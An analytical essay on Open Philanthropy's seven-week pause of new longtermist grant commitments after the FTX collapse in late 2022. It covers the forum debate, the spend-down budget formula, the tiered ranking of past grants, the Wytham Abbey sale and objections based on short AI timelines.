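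Many readers of Karnofsky's post accepted that the bar should rise but disagreed about what to do in the meantime. The morning after it appeared, a commenter called Jakob advised Open Philanthropy to increase its longtermist spending significantly for about a year. He pointed out that it had said for years that it lacked good projects ready to start. Now there were projects already running that people it trusted had checked, and it could fund them with less investigation than usual.

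Jakob also wanted Open Philanthropy to act as an "insurer of last resort". A sudden loss of funding could do lasting damage to the careers of people who had founded projects in good faith, and some might leave the movement or choose safer work. Future founders would be watching how the community treated the current ones. Zachary Rudolph, another commenter, worried that if an organisation's staff took other jobs, it could be very hard to replace them or restart the work.

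James Ozden objected that a grant from the Future Fund was weak evidence that a project deserved one from Open Philanthropy. He thought the Future Fund had probably applied a lower bar when money was plentiful, so some of its choices would not meet a proper standard once money was scarce. Berger later admitted that FTX's commitments had lowered Open Philanthropy's own bar for some grants, which supports Ozden's view.

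Ozden also doubted that rescue funding would stay temporary. Technology shares were down, and he expected one or two years of slow growth, so a project that was too weak for Open Philanthropy might still have no other funder a year later. For such projects, he preferred grants of about three months, to help people move on to something else.

The two disagreed less than it first seemed. In a later comment Jakob agreed that the bar should probably rise somewhat, and he suggested asking the Future Fund's former team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about and funding roughly those. Michael Dickens, another commenter, said he agreed with both men and with Karnofsky. The remaining dispute was over projects below the new bar. Funding them for a year uses money that could have gone to better projects, so it makes sense only if they are likely to find another funder or if closing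 them would destroy something that costs much more to rebuild. Nobody in the discussion had data on either condition.

A commenter named Denkenberger questioned whether the bar needed to rise. He argued that if the movement continued to produce billionaires, donors could keep spending at the 2022 rate, or even faster, despite the loss of FTX. In the logarithmic rule, F is the funding that a field can expect over many years, so it includes money from future donors. In the invented example with $30 billion from the Future Fund and $20 billion from everyone else, a one-in-three chance of another donor with $30 billion raises the expected total after the collapse from $20 billion to $30 billion. The next dollar is then 1.7 times as valuable as before the collapse, instead of 2.5 times.

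The prospect of new donors is a good reason to raise the bar by less, but it would justify leaving the bar where it was only if staff expected those donors to replace everything the Future Fund would have given. Staff had just been badly wrong about one billionaire, so they had reason to be careful about counting on new donors.

Jakob took the argument further, writing that a funder that can predict its bar will fall should probably lower it now. Suppose it refuses a grant worth 6 per dollar this year and expects to approve one worth 4 next year. Ignoring investment returns, it would do better to make the first grant and skip the second. A funder that kept making such swaps would end up expecting its bar neither to rise nor to fall. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, meaning that the best forecast of its future value is its value today. Jakob wasn't sure exactly what conditions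 the argument needs.

It did not support leaving the bar alone in November 2022, as Jakob himself said. FTX's unexpected collapse removed money that staff had been counting on for decades, so the bar they should have expected for future years rose along with the bar for that year.

Will Aldred suggested that Open Philanthropy instead move some money from global health to longtermist work. He argued that FTX's collapse had changed the balance between the two causes and that the move could restore it. Jonathan Paulson asked whether Open Philanthropy had moved money the other way when FTX arrived as a funder. Tyler Johnston checked its grants database, saw no such shift, and thought the longtermist share of grants might even have risen in 2022.

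Jack Lewars doubted that any money would need to move. He believed that Open Philanthropy judged all its grants by the same measure, on which GiveWell's charities did extremely well, so he did not expect the Future Fund's projects to beat them by much. But the longtermist side had no such measure. Open Philanthropy divided its money between portfolios partly by worldview diversification, the principle that a donor should spread its giving across different moral outlooks instead of putting everything into whichever looks best on one calculation. Oscar Delaney asked whether that principle ruled out a shift when funding conditions changed, and Nuño Sempere replied that it was not really set up for a situation like this.

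Readers were almost evenly split on Aldred's proposal, which had an agreement score of minus one after 50 votes. Karnofsky had said in the post that he expected no immediate changes to global health. By the end of 2023, Open Philanthropy had moved in the direction Aldred proposed, giving GiveWell less money and planning to spend more on catastrophic risks.

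## Pausing most new commitments in November and December 2022

On 8 November 2022 FTX stopped most customer withdrawals, and a larger exchange, Binance, made a tentative offer to buy it. Binance dropped the offer the next day. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and at 22:23 UTC that day Karnofsky posted his comments on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

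Karnofsky wrote before the outcome of that week's events was known, and he admitted that he had little understanding of what was going on. His main reason for a higher bar was that Open Philanthropy would have to choose among many more projects if the FTX Foundation stopped or greatly reduced its grants. The same day, the EA Forum's editors added a note to its *Future Fund* entry warning that it would probably be incorrect for a while. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues gave grantees an email address but could offer answers only "in our personal capacities".

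Karnofsky's other two reasons did not depend on FTX. Open Philanthropy's available capital had fallen over the year, and the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's spending on it were both growing, which he expected to continue. Staff had known about both for months without stopping grants. FTX's collapse was sudden, and they could not tell how much it should change the bar. Karnofsky said they might end up reducing support for many projects or for relatively few.

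Open Philanthropy paused because Karnofsky wanted about a month to work out new guidance before staff promised more money. It was not short of cash, and he still expected it to spend billions of dollars on its longtermist areas over the coming decades.

### What stopped and what continued

The pause covered new funding commitments in all three longtermist programmes: AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth. Within them, Open Philanthropy would still pay for:

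- time-sensitive requests that seemed highly likely to clear the new bar, especially fairly small ones
- commitments it had already made
- whatever its core grantees needed to avoid costly disruptions to their work

Open Philanthropy's open calls for applications stayed open by default, but staff would delay evaluating most of the applications they received. This mainly affected people without an established relationship with the funder. In its review of 2022, Open Philanthropy said it had found hundreds of promising grants to individuals and small projects through a series of open calls that year.

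The exception for urgent requests was hard to apply because nobody yet knew where the new bar was. A grantmaker could approve a request only if it would pass any bar that Open Philanthropy was likely to choose. It was unclear whether the exception covered an applicant whose salary ran out in December but whose project was merely good. Karnofsky also did not define "core grantee". An organisation that had received several grants could guess that it was one, but a researcher on a first grant probably could not.

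Karnofsky expected to ask many applicants to wait for a month or so but thought Open Philanthropy was likely to fund them within three months. Within days, Open Philanthropy opened a separate call for former Future Fund grantees, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. Staff aimed to answer non-urgent requests within six weeks but warned that borderline cases might take longer while they reconsidered the bar.

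### Grants awarded during the pause

Open Philanthropy's award dates show no sign of a pause. In AI and community growth alone, it dated at least 24 grants, worth about $28 million, to November and December 2022. That is about $14 million a month, compared with about $12 million a month from January to October.

The main reason is probably that awards lag behind decisions. Open Philanthropy says an investigator tells the applicant once a grant has conditional approval. The grants team then collects the details it needs, which can take a week for a simple grant and a few weeks for one to a university or foreign organisation. Open Philanthropy formally recommends the grant after that. Staff may therefore have approved many of the November awards before 10 November, and any drop in approvals would appear mostly in the awards of early 2023.

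The largest November award in these two programmes was $5.16 million to the Center for AI Safety, which does technical research and helps bring more people into the field, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*. The grant was not small and general support is not obviously urgent, so it seems most likely that Open Philanthropy approved it before the pause.

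The exceptions fit some other awards better. Open Philanthropy recommended about $3.6 million that month for the third cohort of MATS, a programme that trains new AI alignment researchers through lectures, workshops and mentoring. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* and *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* list the grants to the two organisations that received the money. A training cohort has a start date, and the organisers would have found it hard to keep mentors and scholars while a funder rethought its standards.

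In December, $11.4 million of the $16.7 million awarded went to the Effective Ventures Foundation for general support. Effective Ventures was the legal home of several of the movement's central organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some of them had relied on FTX money. Effective Ventures looks like the kind of core grantee Karnofsky wanted to protect, although Open Philanthropy may have planned the grant well before the crisis.

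Small grants also made up a larger share than usual. Fourteen of the 24 (58%) were for $250,000 or less, compared with 39% of awards in the same two programmes from January to October. With so few grants, the difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if staff used the exception for small requests. In biosecurity, the grants that Open Philanthropy lists from around the turn of the year include $31,099 for policy work in Australia, $60,000 for an event on far-UVC light and $75,000 for a memoir of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines.

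Staff made at least one new promise in these weeks that was unrelated to any existing grantee. The Future Fund had been running a prize for arguments that might change its views on AI. In a comment on Karnofsky's post on 11 November, Greg Colbourn asked Open Philanthropy to continue the prize. Two weeks later he reported that Open Philanthropy planned something similar for early 2023.

### Seven weeks, then a month without a public notice

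Karnofsky had hoped for clarity "within a month or so", which would have meant about 10 December. On 30 January 2023, in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, he wrote that the pause had stopped applying about a month earlier. It had therefore lasted around seven weeks, ending only about three weeks later than he had hoped. When it ended, about six weeks remained of the three months in which he had expected to fund many of the waiting applicants. But applicants also had to wait for the queue to clear, and Open Philanthropy did not publish the size of the queue.

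The delay in announcing the end of the pause is harder to defend. Karnofsky explained only that it had taken some additional time to write about it publicly. Throughout January, Open Philanthropy's grantmakers had new guidance and could approve grants, while outsiders had only the November post. A careful reader could work out that the month had passed and that the open calls were still accepting applications, but could not tell from the post whether staff were evaluating those applications again or how much stricter they had become.

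Applicants who were already talking to a grantmaker may have heard privately that the pause had ended. Someone deciding in January whether to apply or take another job would reasonably have assumed that Open Philanthropy was still holding most requests. Karnofsky noted in the January post that strong applicants sometimes underestimated their chances, and encouraged people to err on the side of applying. Strong applicants who doubted their chances had the most to lose from believing for a month that the pause was still on.

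A short notice would have been easy to publish, since Karnofsky had already edited the November post on 13 November to say he now thought it very likely that FTX had committed fraud. One more line at the end of December, saying that the pause was over and details would follow, would have told applicants most of what they needed to know.

In a comment on the November post, Rockwell Schwartz asked for any early indication of new funding gaps, because Giving Tuesday and the rest of the year-end giving season were close. Donors who gave in December had to guess which projects Open Philanthropy would stop supporting. If they guessed wrong, they could pay for work it would have funded anyway and miss a good project that had fallen just below its new bar.

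The November announcement itself was prompt, and another funder's troubles show how much that mattered. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the effective altruism movement, had received $4.9 million from Open Philanthropy that September. In early December, rumours spread that it had stopped making grants. Readers compared notes in *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking*, a question posted on the EA Forum on 6 December. The group High Impact Engineers described what had happened to its grant:

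1. It received approval in September.
2. About three weeks before the discussion, it received a message that Effective Ventures, which housed the fund, had paused grantmaking and payments.
3. The week before it wrote, it received confirmation that the grant would go ahead, and it signed an agreement.
4. The day before it wrote, it learned that the payment was still delayed.

The head of EA Funds, which runs the Infrastructure Fund, replied that staff were still evaluating applications and paying grants, but more slowly than usual, and that they had told most grantees. Applicants who needed a decision within two weeks could email him with "URGENT" in the subject line. By then people were betting on a prediction market about when payments would resume. One commenter had decided not to give through Effective Ventures that year, partly because it had not published financial reassurances like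 Open Philanthropy's. The commenter also worried that FTX's creditors might reclaim money from Effective Ventures.

Open Philanthropy's pause was harder on applicants because some other funders, including the Infrastructure Fund, had also slowed down. The Infrastructure Fund's head even suggested that applicants try Open Philanthropy.

### The alternatives to a soft pause

Open Philanthropy could have kept approving grants under its old guidance until the new guidance was ready. Applicants would have faced no delay, but Open Philanthropy would have made some grants that it soon regretted. Haydn Belfield, a commenter on the January post, counted about $235 million of longtermist grants from July 2021 to the end of 2022, or $13 million a month. Seven weeks at that rate is about $21 million. If 45% of that fell below the new bar, as Karnofsky estimated for past spending, the regretted grants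 would have totaled roughly $10 million.

Most of that money would still have done some good. If those grants were half as good per dollar as the weakest grant above the new bar, the loss would be equivalent to wasting $5 million. That is a small sum for a funder that expected to spend billions, but the estimate is probably too low, because former Future Fund grantees were about to apply in large numbers and many would have passed the old bar. Some grants also last two years or more, and new grantees reasonably expect renewals.

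Waiting was also easier to reverse than making a grant. Open Philanthropy can still make a postponed grant a month later, but because it honours its commitments, it cannot easily take back a grant it made under the wrong bar. A seven-week delay does little harm to an applicant with six months of money left, but an applicant with no money left may lose staff who will not come back, and a later grant may then achieve much less.

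A complete stop would have been simpler to run and would have treated applicants more equally, because under the soft pause a well-known organisation had a better chance of qualifying as urgent or core. It would also have removed the incentive to describe every request as urgent. The main argument against it is that it would have harmed projects with fixed dates and organisations that had just lost their FTX grants, when that money was hardest to replace. Open Philanthropy would have saved some staff time but risked damaging grantees it had spent years supporting.

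A provisional higher bar is the most attractive alternative to the pause. On 11 November Karnofsky could have told his grantmakers to approve roughly the top third of what they usually funded, reject the bottom third and hold the rest. Under the new bar, about 40% of past spending clearly qualified, 30% qualified under some conditions and 30% did not qualify. The provisional split would have been close to this, though nobody knew that at the time.

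Strong applicants would have received their money in November or December, and weak ones would have been rejected then and could have started looking for other funders or other work. Under the soft pause, a request that was neither urgent nor promising waited with the others, which did not help the applicant or Open Philanthropy.

The plan had three drawbacks. Open Philanthropy had no ranking of its past grants when the crisis began, so two grantmakers told to approve the top third might have drawn the line in different places. Team leads would have had to apply the rule while also ranking their own teams' past grants, so time spent on new applications would have delayed the permanent bar. A wrong rejection can do lasting harm if the applicant gives up a project that the final bar would have allowed.

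These drawbacks justify a pause of a few weeks better than one of several months. Urgent requests already faced a provisional higher bar during the soft pause, and staff could have applied it to all other requests once they had a draft of the ranking. Karnofsky did not say when in those seven weeks the draft was ready.

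## Setting the new line: a yearly budget and a ranked list of grants

To set the guidance that ended the pause, staff estimated how much the longtermist programmes could afford to spend each year and ranked the programmes' recent grants to see which ones a given budget would have covered. Karnofsky described this work in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, calling it a "very messy, pragmatic exercise", and said Open Philanthropy might adjust the bar again as it improved the method.

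### How much to spend each year

Moskovitz and Tuna plan to give away virtually all of their wealth within their lifetimes, so staff asked how much yearly spending would use up the longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. The amount depends on the number of years chosen and the return on the remaining money.

Suppose a funder has capital K, earns a return of r a year after inflation, and spends the same amount S at the end of each year. After one year it has K(1 + r) − S. Left alone, the capital would grow to K(1 + r)^n in n years. The yearly spending, together with the returns that money would have earned, takes out S[(1 + r)^n − 1]/r over the same period. The capital reaches zero when the two amounts are equal, so

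S/K = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

Banks use the same formula to work out mortgage payments. Karnofsky assumed a return of 5%. For a 20-year plan, (1.05)^−20 is about 0.377, and 0.05 / (1 − 0.377) gives 8.0% of the original capital each year. For a 50-year plan, the formula gives 5.5%. At the same return, a funder that spends a little under 5% a year never runs out of money.

Karnofsky wrote that the difference between 20 and 50 years was "not huge". At a 5% return, a $1 billion fund can spend about $80 million a year over 20 years or $55 million a year over 50. Returns cover $50 million of either sum in the first year, so spending down the capital adds less than one might expect. The assumed return makes a similar difference. At 3%, the fund can spend 6.7% a year over 20 years or 3.9% over 50, and at 7% it can spend 9.4% or 7.2%.

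Staff also had to decide how much of the fortune to count as longtermist capital. Karnofsky assumed that longtermist work would end up with 30% to 50% of all the money available to Open Philanthropy. The lower figure was roughly longtermist work's share of past funding. He called the assumption conservative because the unfinished review of how to divide money between the two portfolios might give longtermist work more than half.

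The table applies his percentages to an invented total of $10 billion.

| Longtermist share | Yearly budget, 50-year plan | Yearly budget, 20-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| 30% ($3 billion) | $164 million | $241 million |
| 50% ($5 billion) | $274 million | $401 million |

Raising the longtermist share from 30% to 50% increases the longtermist budget by two thirds, while shortening the horizon from 50 years to 20 increases it by a little under half. The unfinished review therefore mattered more to that budget than the choice of horizon.

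### Working back to the capital

Karnofsky did not publish a budget in dollars, but he said that longtermist spending could "roughly double" before it was on pace to use up the capital in about 20 years. That pace is 8% a year, so Open Philanthropy expected to spend about 4% of its longtermist capital a year at first.

Belfield's count of $235 million in public grants over 18 months comes to about $157 million a year. If Karnofsky had that level of spending in mind, the longtermist capital was about $4 billion. If that was 30% to 50% of the total available to Open Philanthropy, the total was about $8 billion to $13 billion. These estimates rest on uncertain inputs, and Belfield's count is the least reliable of them.

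Belfield used Open Philanthropy's public list, which was incomplete. His ten largest grants do not include about $23 million for Wytham Abbey, the conference venue near Oxford, or the $11.4 million that Effective Ventures received in December 2022. Adding those two brings the total to about $270 million, or $180 million a year, and the implied capital to $4.5 billion. Amounts also change after publication. Belfield listed $14.5 million for a group of AI alignment projects that Good Ventures' *Grants Database* now lists at $16.6 million. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) thought the public database might still be missing as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks.

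Karnofsky's remark could also mean that spending could double from what it would have been if only the past grants above the new bar had been funded. That would be about $86 million a year and would imply capital of only $2.1 billion, or $4 billion to $7 billion for Open Philanthropy as a whole. The first reading fits better, because the foundation alone had $4 billion in June 2022 and Moskovitz still owned a great deal outside it.

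Spending 4% of the capital a year while earning a 5% return would let the capital grow, so Karnofsky's plan relied on spending catching up. He assumed that good opportunities would grow faster than capital for a few years and then at about the same rate. In the long run he wanted to be on pace to spend the money within about 20 years, and he hoped other funders would have arrived by then.

Starting low also gave some protection against another crash. If a funder spending 8% a year loses half its capital, it is then spending 16% of what remains, and at a 5% return the money lasts less than eight years. A funder spending 4% would be spending 8% after the same loss, which is still the 20-year pace. Karnofsky did not give this as a reason for starting low, but it was a sensible precaution when available assets had just fallen by almost half.

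By March 2024, Berger was aiming to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if Open Philanthropy could find enough projects above the bar. Doubling would have used all the room Karnofsky had left in the budget if the capital had stayed the same size, but available assets had recovered from a little over 50% of their end-of-2021 level to about 75%. If the longtermist share had stayed the same, doubled spending would have been only about 5.5% of the capital, the 50-year pace.

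### Ranking eighteen months of grants

To work out which requests to approve within the budget, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made over the previous 18 months. Each team lead ranked their own team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the results into a master list, mostly deferring to the team leads but also using his own judgment. The rankings combined rough estimates of impact with the intuitions of the people who had made the grants.

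The rule was that if Open Philanthropy could make only one of two grants, the one it would choose should rank higher. Rankers could apply this without estimating how much good either grant would do. It was easier to apply within a programme than between programmes. A biosecurity lead would know whether a far-UVC study was a better grant than a fellowship for students, but might not know whether it was better than a grant to an AI policy institute. Karnofsky probably had more influence on the ranking between programmes than on the ranking within them.

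Taken literally, the rule could push small grants towards the bottom of the list simply because they were small. Suppose a $10 million grant does 9 units of good per dollar, a $100,000 grant does 10, and any money left over does 5 elsewhere. A funder that can make only one of the grants should choose the large one, which produces 90 million units, over the small one, which produces 1 million plus 49.5 million from the leftover money. But the small grant does more good per dollar, so a funder drawing a line through a ranked list wants it above the line.

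Karnofsky at first defended this preference for large grants, but after further discussion he decided that impact per dollar was the better measure. His instructions to the rankers had been vague about which measure to use, and he suspected that most of them had used impact per dollar anyway. If some did not, the error would have hurt individuals and small projects most.

Staff sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately. The first $1 million for an organisation might rank far above the next $1 million, because the organisation would spend the first on its best work and the next on things it could do without. The higher bar could therefore reduce a grant without eliminating it.

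The list also included grants from FTX-linked funders. If it had contained only Open Philanthropy's own grants, a flat budget would have covered all of them, and the exercise would have given no reason to raise the bar. Karnofsky did not publish how many FTX grants were on the list or what they were worth, so outsiders cannot reproduce the calculation.

### Where the line fell

Staff divided the ranked list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. They then looked at how much Open Philanthropy would spend if it funded everything in tier 2 and better, everything in tier 3 and better, and so on. Karnofsky reported broad agreement on a cutoff, reached with "a heavy dose of intuition":

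- Fund everything in tier 4 or better.
- Fund tier 5 if the investigation would not take too much time, and without implying very long-term support, because the bar might rise again.
- Do not fund anything lower.

The conditions on tier 5 are reasonable for grants near the bar. Such a grant does only slightly more good than the money would do elsewhere, so a few weeks of a grantmaker's time can be worth more than that gain. Open Philanthropy could also cut tier 5 first if better projects arrived.

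Karnofsky said that about 40% of recent longtermist spending would have qualified for tier 4 or better and 70% for tier 5 or better. His 55% is the midpoint of those two shares, which cover only Open Philanthropy's own grants. The table converts the shares to dollars using Belfield's count. Each amount would be about 15% higher if the two missing grants were included.

| Grants that qualify | Share of dollars | Over 18 months | Per year |
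|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 4 and better | 40% | $94 million | $63 million |
| Karnofsky's point estimate | 55% | $129 million | $86 million |
| Tier 5 and better | 70% | $165 million | $110 million |
| All grants | 100% | $235 million | $157 million |

If spending stayed flat, about $71 million a year that had gone to projects below the new line would be available to former FTX grantees and new applicants.

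You can infer very little about a typical applicant from the shares, because a few large grants made up most of the spending. Belfield counted 142 grants, the smallest $2,400. The ten largest came to $129 million, 55% of the total. The largest, $38.9 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was a sixth of the total, so moving it across the line would change the share of qualifying dollars by 17 points.

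If the ten largest grants had all qualified and every other grant had failed, 55% of the dollars would have qualified but only 7% of the grants. If seven of the ten largest had failed and every other grant had qualified, 55% of the dollars would still have qualified, but so would 95% of the grants. Both cases are unlikely, but Karnofsky's figures do not rule out either.

Belfield asked whether a new project would now have to rank above the average longtermist grant of the past 18 months. This is roughly right if "average" means the grant that received the middle dollar, but it could be badly wrong if it means the middle grant, which was much smaller. Rubi J. Hudson asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations, which would have settled most of this uncertainty. Karnofsky answered several other comments in March 2023 but not that one.

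Investigators had to judge whether a new request was at least as good value as the weaker tier 4 grants, and Karnofsky assumed they would know some of those grants well enough to do so. This approach suits a small team that has worked together for years. But Open Philanthropy had almost doubled its staff in 2022, according to Berger, so some people using the guidance may have had little experience of the grants that defined the bar.

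### Wytham Abbey below the line

Open Philanthropy has named very few of the grants that fell below the new bar. The best documented is Wytham Abbey, a manor house more than 500 years old that Effective Ventures bought in April 2022 for £14.9 million, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Wytham Abbey, the £15 Million Castle Effective Altruism Must Sell* (2024). Good Ventures lists two grants for it, totalling £17.3 million, for the purchase, renovation and running costs. Effective Ventures planned to host conferences and workshops there. If the house proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, it would sell the house and put the proceeds towards its own operations.

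At $23 million, Wytham would have been the second largest grant on Belfield's list. If staff counted it at full price, it made up about a fifth of the 45% of spending that fell below the new bar.

When the grant came up for renewal, Open Philanthropy evaluated the venue again. Max Daniel, who did most of that work, explained his reasoning in a forum discussion, *Is there going to be a post-mortem including an explanation*. He left the purchase price aside at first and compared the running costs with what Open Philanthropy would pay for the benefits of the events held there. With the same events and running costs, the benefits were comfortably worth the cost under the bar in force when Open Philanthropy made the grant, but clearly not worth it under the new bar.

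Daniel then asked whether the venue was likely to improve. He found this a much closer call, as he expected lower costs and more benefits, but he was not optimistic enough to recommend more funding. The number of bedrooms and bathrooms limited the kinds of event the building suited, and bad publicity made some organisations reluctant to use it. He ranked publicity among his ten most important considerations but not his top three.

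Another donor might have paid the running costs, so Daniel considered separately whether to sell the house. He compared its likely growth in value with the return on other investments, and counted the rent Effective Ventures gave up by using the house itself. He concluded that keeping it would cost more than any realistic outside funding could cover.

Others in the discussion were less sure. One participant, whom Open Philanthropy had consulted briefly before the decision, thought the project was improving and guessed that continued funding might look unwise in 2026 but wise by the early 2030s. Another noted that a venue has high fixed costs, so it becomes less attractive if tighter funding means fewer events. A higher bar can therefore hurt a project like Wytham by reducing both the number of events and what the funder will pay for each one.

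The sale took until November 2025. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto backed charity for under 6m* gives the price in the charity's accounts as £5.95 million, 60% less than Effective Ventures had paid. Net of the resale, the project cost about £11.4 million, or roughly $15 million at the exchange rate of the original grants, before selling fees. Staff had originally put the real cost in the low millions of dollars, because Effective Ventures could resell the house and, they thought, was unlikely to lose most of the investment.

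That forecast also matters to the ranking, because Wytham's impact per dollar could have been several times as high if the ranker counted a cost of a few million instead of the full price. Karnofsky did not say how the exercise treated grants for assets that could be resold.

Berger, as co-chief executive, had not objected to the purchase of the house because he did not see it as a major risk to Open Philanthropy. He later regretted overlooking the harm to people and organisations that had nothing to do with the house, which became a symbol of effective altruist hypocrisy. Grantmakers comparing two projects for their effect on the long-run future could easily miss the same kind of harm.

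### A budget instead of a value

Karnofsky said that staff would ideally have estimated the value per dollar of every present and future grant, as Open Philanthropy had tried to do for global health. For longtermist grants, the natural unit would be something like a reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

He had tried this and seen others try it, but no attempt had produced recommendations he believed or understood well enough to prefer to his informal judgment. He did not think the approach was hopeless, but he expected it to need far more work and preferred to have staff find and evaluate grants.

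A budget is easier to defend because it depends only on the size of the capital and a reasonable rate of spending, but it doesn't account for whether the grants at the margin are good. If every longtermist project became half as effective overnight while other uses of the money stayed the same, the spend-down formula would produce the same budget, and staff would go on funding the top of the list. With a bar set by value, they would move some of the money elsewhere. They would also save more if they expected much better projects in ten years, whereas Karnofsky's method assumed a path for how opportunities would grow.

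A related weakness of the ranking is that it shows the order of the grants but not the size of the gaps between them. For example, five grants might do 100, 95, 90, 85 and 80 units of good per dollar, and another five might do 100, 95, 30, 20 and 10. Both sets would be ranked the same way, but cutting the last two grants would lose a lot of good in the first set and little in the second. Staff who knew the grants would have had some sense of these gaps, and may have used it when they chose tier 4, but they did not record it in a form that others could check.

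This is why Karnofsky could not tell a reader, Benjamin Todd, how far the bar had risen. He said Open Philanthropy used ranks largely because longtermist grants are hard to quantify. The exercise also could not settle how to divide money between the two portfolios, because a rank cannot be converted into the units used for global health.

The method was still a reasonable choice for a few weeks' work, though less suitable as a permanent rule. Staff probably had better grounds for saying that one AI grant was better than another than for saying that either lowered the risk of catastrophe by a particular amount. A budget also kept a mistake about values from causing a surge or a sudden stop in spending.

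### Whether to publish the tiers

The most popular comment on the January post asked Open Philanthropy to publish the full list. The commenter, weeatquince, worked with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. The comment compared the longtermist side unfavourably with GiveWell and with Open Philanthropy's global health work. A published list would show founders what the funder wanted, help other donors find gaps, and let outsiders criticise the judgments. Weeatquince said uncertainty about longtermist funding made Charity Entrepreneurship more hesitant to start organisations that would depend on it.

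Aleks_K, another commenter, gave several reasons against publishing the tiers. Readers would attach the tier to the organisation rather than to the particular grant staff had ranked. They would see only some of the information behind the ranking and draw the wrong conclusions about the bar. An organisation might also have activities in different tiers, and many grantees would want an explanation, which would take up staff time. Weeatquince thought Open Philanthropy could deal with the first problem by removing names and exact amounts.

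In the same discussion, weeatquince misread Open Philanthropy's public grants, believing that none of its longtermist teams had funded policy work outside the United States. Other commenters pointed to a recent grant for health security policy in Australia and to its support for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is British. Open Philanthropy had also given $444,000 to a German think tank for AI policy analysis in March 2022. The mistake supports Aleks_K's worry that people would misread a list of tiers. It also supports weeatquince's case for more disclosure, since Open Philanthropy had published its grants for years and a well-informed reader still could not tell what it funded.

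Jonas Vollmer suggested letting grantees choose whether to publish their tier and volunteered the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented students, even if its tier was poor. Peter Wildeford and Oliver Habryka did the same for Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, two organisations that Open Philanthropy had funded. Linch jokingly offered any organisation he might found in future, "but only if the tier is pretty good". The main problem with voluntary disclosure is that if only grantees with good tiers publish, readers learn what a tier 1 grant looks like but nothing about the line between tiers 5 and 6.

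Belfield thought the idea would take more time than it seemed, because Open Philanthropy would have to contact 100 to 120 grantees, many of whom would want to see their tier and some of whom would dispute it. He proposed publishing only the list of grants that staff had considered, without tiers. A few days later Vollmer withdrew his suggestion because he no longer trusted readers to interpret the tiers correctly. David Manheim still thought that half a dozen volunteers would provide over 90% of the value.

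A published list would also have made the tiers look more precise than they were. Jason, another commenter, noted that staff had compiled the ranking quickly for one purpose and had little reason to distinguish carefully between tiers 1 and 2. He suggested treating each placement as uncertain by one tier in either direction. For a grant in tier 4 or 5, that range runs from certain funding to no funding.

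Telling grantees privately avoids most of these objections. Sanjay and Zach Stein-Perlman proposed it, and Jason thought it was the least Open Philanthropy should do. Wildeford understood that Open Philanthropy had not told grantees their tiers. Some would have argued about their placement, which would have taken time. But a grantee in a low tier could have started looking for other money months before its renewal, and a grantee well above the bar could have stopped worrying. Open Philanthropy could have kept the warning vague, for example by telling each grantee only whether its last grant was clearly above the new bar, near it or below it.

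### The objection from short AI timelines

A plan lasting 20 to 50 years looks odd for a funder that thinks AI might transform the world much sooner. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked whether Open Philanthropy should consider spending at least its AI money within 5 to 10 years. Many forecasters had recently come to expect human-level AI sooner, including Ajeya Cotra, who studied the question at Open Philanthropy, but Cirstea knew of no resulting change in the funder's spending plans. Robi Rahman argued that a 50-year stream of funding for AI alignment made no sense if human-level AI would arrive in 20 years.

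They were asking for a large increase in spending. Under the spend-down formula, with a 5% return, spending all the capital over ten years means spending 13% of the starting capital each year, and doing so over five years means spending 23%. On longtermist capital of about $4 billion, that is roughly $500 million or $900 million a year. Open Philanthropy's recent spending was $157 million by Belfield's count.

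Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that a plan shorter than 20 years would not obviously be right even for someone whose median estimate was well under 20 years. He gave three reasons:

- Extra capital could be valuable in a "crunch time", when transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) is close and it is much clearer what would help.
- Even a 10% to 25% chance that AI takes longer gives some reason to keep money for later.
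- Faster spending would require a lower bar, and the grants below the current one did not look good enough.

The chance of longer timelines cannot by itself justify the planned pace of spending. A funder that put 80% of its capital into a ten-year plan and 20% into a 50-year plan would spend about 11.5% of its capital in the first year, nearly three times the 4% that Karnofsky's remark implies. Most of the case for spending slowly therefore depends on the crunch-time argument and on the quality of the available grants.

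At a 5% return, a dollar grows to $1.63 in ten years, so saving for a crunch time is worthwhile if each dollar spent then does at least 61% as much good as a dollar spent now. Late money might do far more good than that if researchers know by then which safety methods work and need large amounts of computing power to apply them. It might do much less if experienced people are in short supply, because a funder cannot train a researcher in the last six months. Tristan Cook, who had modelled the best pace of spending, reported that his results agreed with Karnofsky's view. His models allowed for a final period in which a funder could spend much of its remaining capital.

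The strongest argument for spending slowly is that the additional grants would not have been good enough, but this is also the hardest argument for an outsider to test. A ten-year plan would have required Open Philanthropy to give about three times as much as it had recently been giving, when it had just judged 45% of those recent grants to be below its bar. Former FTX grantees could have absorbed some of the extra money. Karnofsky said he had "eyeballed the stack rank" before concluding that the remaining opportunities were not strong enough.

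But the list included only grants that Open Philanthropy's staff had been able to find, and the team was small for its budget. Berger wrote in 2024 that longtermist grantmaking had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of programme staff had only doubled. He concluded that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly to take all the opportunities that came with growing interest in AI risk. A larger team might have found better projects or helped people start them. So a funder that expects transformative AI within ten years and lacks good grants has reason to hire more grantmakers as well as to save money.

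## What the higher bar meant for AI safety applicants

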